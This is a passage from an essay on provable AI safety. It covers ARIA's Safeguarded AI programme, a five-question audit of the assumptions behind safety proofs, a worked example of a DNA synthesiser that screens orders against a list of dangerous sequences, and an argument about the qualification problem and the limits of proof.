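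Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and intends to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. It is due to end in late 2027.

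ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. ARIA cancelled the planned second round of cyber-physical projects but let the existing ones finish. One of the cyber-physical teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies to build and test AI tools. The page gives no measured results for any project. ARIA is taking applications for a few more projects in quarterly rounds, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026.

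The change of plan postpones the kind of demonstration that would have answered the critics. A firewall is much easier to model than a power grid, because people wrote its code and can read every line. The change doesn't prove the critics right, though, since ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress rather than to any failure to model the physical world.

Proofs about software have since become much easier to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how AI agents and human reviewers verified the compiled code of the encryption library in Signal, a messaging app. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of formal proof about the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the processor's instructions implement it. They flagged about 1 per cent of the code for people to review. According to UA.News'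 *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, the project took four weeks and didn't cover the whole app. The proof failed, as it should, when the researchers tried it on older versions with known flaws.

This is impressive, but it addresses only part of the dispute. Critics had already expected AI to help prove theorems; they doubted it would help as much with modelling the world and writing specifications. In the Signal project, the agents also wrote the formal description of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. If that description is wrong, the proof may not hold for real phones. A verified compiler had this kind of problem because its processor model omitted a limit on the size of numbers.

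Learned world models have improved too, but mainly at prediction. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, Zou (2026) argues that safety assurance needs more than prediction. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing what would happen to a particular vehicle if visibility got worse or a sensor degraded. Zou writes that operational assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints often remain outside the learned model. The post is one researcher's argument and reports no experiments, but it identifies what an auditor would find missing from a level 1 model.

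Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him saying that the science needed to assume advanced AI systems are reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time". He thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the downsides.

### Auditing each closure

As AI systems take over more of the proving, Ammann expects that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". An auditor can therefore spend less time on the proof and more on the *closures*, the premises that treat whatever the model omits as absent, false, unchanged or within limits. These include defaults, closed tables, lists of causes, lists of objects and numerical bounds. For each one, the auditor asks five questions:

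1. **What exactly does it cover?** "The table is complete" is too vague to check. "The table lists every antibiotic allergy that patients reported in interviews since Monday" is specific enough.
2. **Who vouches for it?** This should be a named person who is in a position to know. The nurse can vouch for what Ben told her, but not for an allergy he has never discovered.
3. **If it is wrong, does the proof become unsafe or only cautious?** The auditor imagines that the world contains one thing the closure excludes, and checks whether the theorem could then be false. An unrecorded allergy could make it false, whereas an allergy recorded by mistake only delays a dose.
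4. **Can anyone observe the failure, and how soon?** A sensor can detect weak brakes while the robot is still far from a trolley. The first sign of a missing allergy may be the patient's rash.
5. **What happens then?** Somebody has to write down the response, check that there is time for it, and make sure that it doesn't rely on the closure that has just failed.

The third and fourth answers largely determine what to do. If an error only makes the system cautious, the hospital can accept it as long as the delays are tolerable. If an error is unsafe but people can notice it in time, the closure needs a monitor and a fallback. If people can notice an unsafe error only after the harm, the modeller should widen the model, build a physical barrier or narrow the claim. If none of these is possible, the guarantee should state the closure in its first sentence, where the people who rely on it will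 read it.

If the proof needs a closure that nobody will vouch for, the hospital has no guarantee yet.

### A DNA synthesiser that cannot make a pathogen

A DNA synthesiser is a machine that builds strands of DNA from four chemical units in the order a user specifies. It is a standard example in the dispute because a single failure could be catastrophic and some users may try to cause one.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals. The first is a synthesiser that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". This requires a list of sequences, and they class it among the easy tasks that don't need complex world modelling. The second is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease, and therefore a great deal of biology. Critics mostly attack the second proposal, and defenders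 can fairly object that the first is far more modest.

It helps to separate three claims about the machine:

- **Software:** the controller never starts an order that contains a sequence on the forbidden list.
- **Physical operation:** the machine never produces a strand that contains a sequence on the list.
- **Harm:** nobody can use the machine's products to cause a dangerous disease.

Current methods could prove the software claim. The list and the order are both data, so a program can compare them, and a proof can cover every possible order. The physical claim needs further premises about valves, chemicals and tampering. The harm claim needs premises about biology and about what people later do with the strands.

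An audit of the main closures might give these results:

| Closure | Who could vouch for it | If it is wrong | When people would notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: every order passes through the screening program | the developers, with a proof | unsafe | during tests with harmless marked sequences | lock the machine |
| Physical: only the verified controller can run the chemistry | the manufacturer and an inspector | unsafe | when a tamper sensor reacts, if nobody has defeated it | erase the machine's keys, so that it stops |
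| Physical: the strands match the order, within a measured error rate | a testing laboratory | possibly unsafe | when the laboratory checks samples | destroy the batch |
| Harm: the list contains every dangerous sequence | biologists, but only for known dangers | unsafe | perhaps only when people fall ill | extend the list, too late for strands already made |
| Harm: nobody combines the strands with others into something dangerous | nobody | unsafe | perhaps only when people fall ill | none that the machine can carry out |

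The list may also contain harmless sequences. This error only makes the machine too cautious, and a researcher whose order it refuses can ask for a review.

Critics argue that proving the harm claim would require simulating the whole human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of about two billion atoms, and a human body has roughly 36 trillion cells. Defenders reasonably reply that to rule out infection by a virus, it is enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with any protein on the cell's surface. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, for example, that would take 50,000 small simulations. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but this errs on the side of caution.

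The reply shows that nobody has to simulate a body, but it relies on its own closed-world assumption that a virus enters a cell only through one such pair of proteins. Some viruses need several proteins acting together, which a check of single pairs might miss. The check also doesn't cover toxins or crop diseases. Defenders concede that their wider plan for screening and countermeasures is too hard for current technology.

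Using probabilities doesn't justify the broad claim either, because users choose their orders. Suppose the screening wrongly passes one in a million of the sequences it should reject. The risk from each dangerous order would be tiny if such orders were random, but someone who knows of a sequence that the screening wrongly passes can order it, and it will pass every time. Against an attacker, a bound on the error per step has to hold for every possible order, and an average over past orders doesn't establish that.

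An accurate certificate for the machine would therefore read something like, "While its seals are intact and its software is unchanged, this machine makes no strand containing a sequence on the current list, within the stated error rate." This guarantee would be worth having because it would stop some attacks and leave a clear record of what the list omits, but it would fall far short of proving that the machine cannot make a dangerous pathogen.

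### From preconditions to the limits of proof

The qualification problem seems to support a general argument against safety proofs:

1. Nobody can list every condition on which the success of a real action depends.
2. To prove that a system is safe, somebody has to list those conditions.
3. So nobody can prove that a system is safe.

The first premise is the qualification problem, and there is little reason to doubt it for actions in an open environment. The second premise is true of only some safety claims.

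The argument from the qualification problem holds when safety depends on an action succeeding. If a patient's heart stops and a robot has to bring adrenaline within two minutes, a jammed lift, a locked door or a spilled drink could kill the patient, and the list of possible obstacles is endless. A similar problem arises for an aircraft that has to stay in the air. The argument also holds when the causes of harm are open-ended, as with new pathogens or persuasive messages, and it is strongest when an attacker is looking for a condition that nobody listed.

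The second premise is false when safety requires only that something does not happen. The delivery axiom omits countless reasons why Dev might fail to receive penicillin, but none of them invalidates a proof that the robot won't give it to him. Designers can take advantage of this by, for example, making a DNA synthesiser require a fresh signed permission for every order. If the network fails, the key expires or the program crashes, no permission arrives and the machine makes nothing. The proof still needs a complete list of the ways to start the machine without permission, but engineers can design the machine so that there are few.

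Bounds avoid the premise in another way, by replacing the list of conditions with a limit on their combined effect. Bridge builders have long worked this way. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this by calculating loads and leaving a margin, not by listing everything that might happen to a bridge. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because confidence in bridges also comes from a long record of similar ones, and wind and traffic don't search for weak points as an AI system might.

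A sceptic can apply the same argument to the bound itself. The robot's brakes might fall below their guaranteed minimum for a reason nobody foresaw, as they did on the wet floor, so nobody can prove an *unconditional* claim about a physical system. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a writer who goes further and calls hard theoretical guarantees impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in "unpredictable and unknown environments". This is right if a hard guarantee is one with no premises about the environment, but the same is true of guarantees for bridges and brakes. This objection doesn't count against a guarantee that states its bound, as long as there is good evidence for the bound.

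The remaining option, and often the most practical, is to narrow the claim. Whether "no patient ever receives a harmful drug" is true depends on visitors, pharmacists and the patients themselves. A narrower claim, such as "the robot's drawer stays locked unless the patient's record shows a completed allergy check", depends on a lock, a program and a database. The hospital can prove most of the narrower claim and test the rest, but it still needs other protections against wrong records and drugs from other sources. If the supplier advertises the robot as "provably safe", the hospital may decide it no longer needs those protections.
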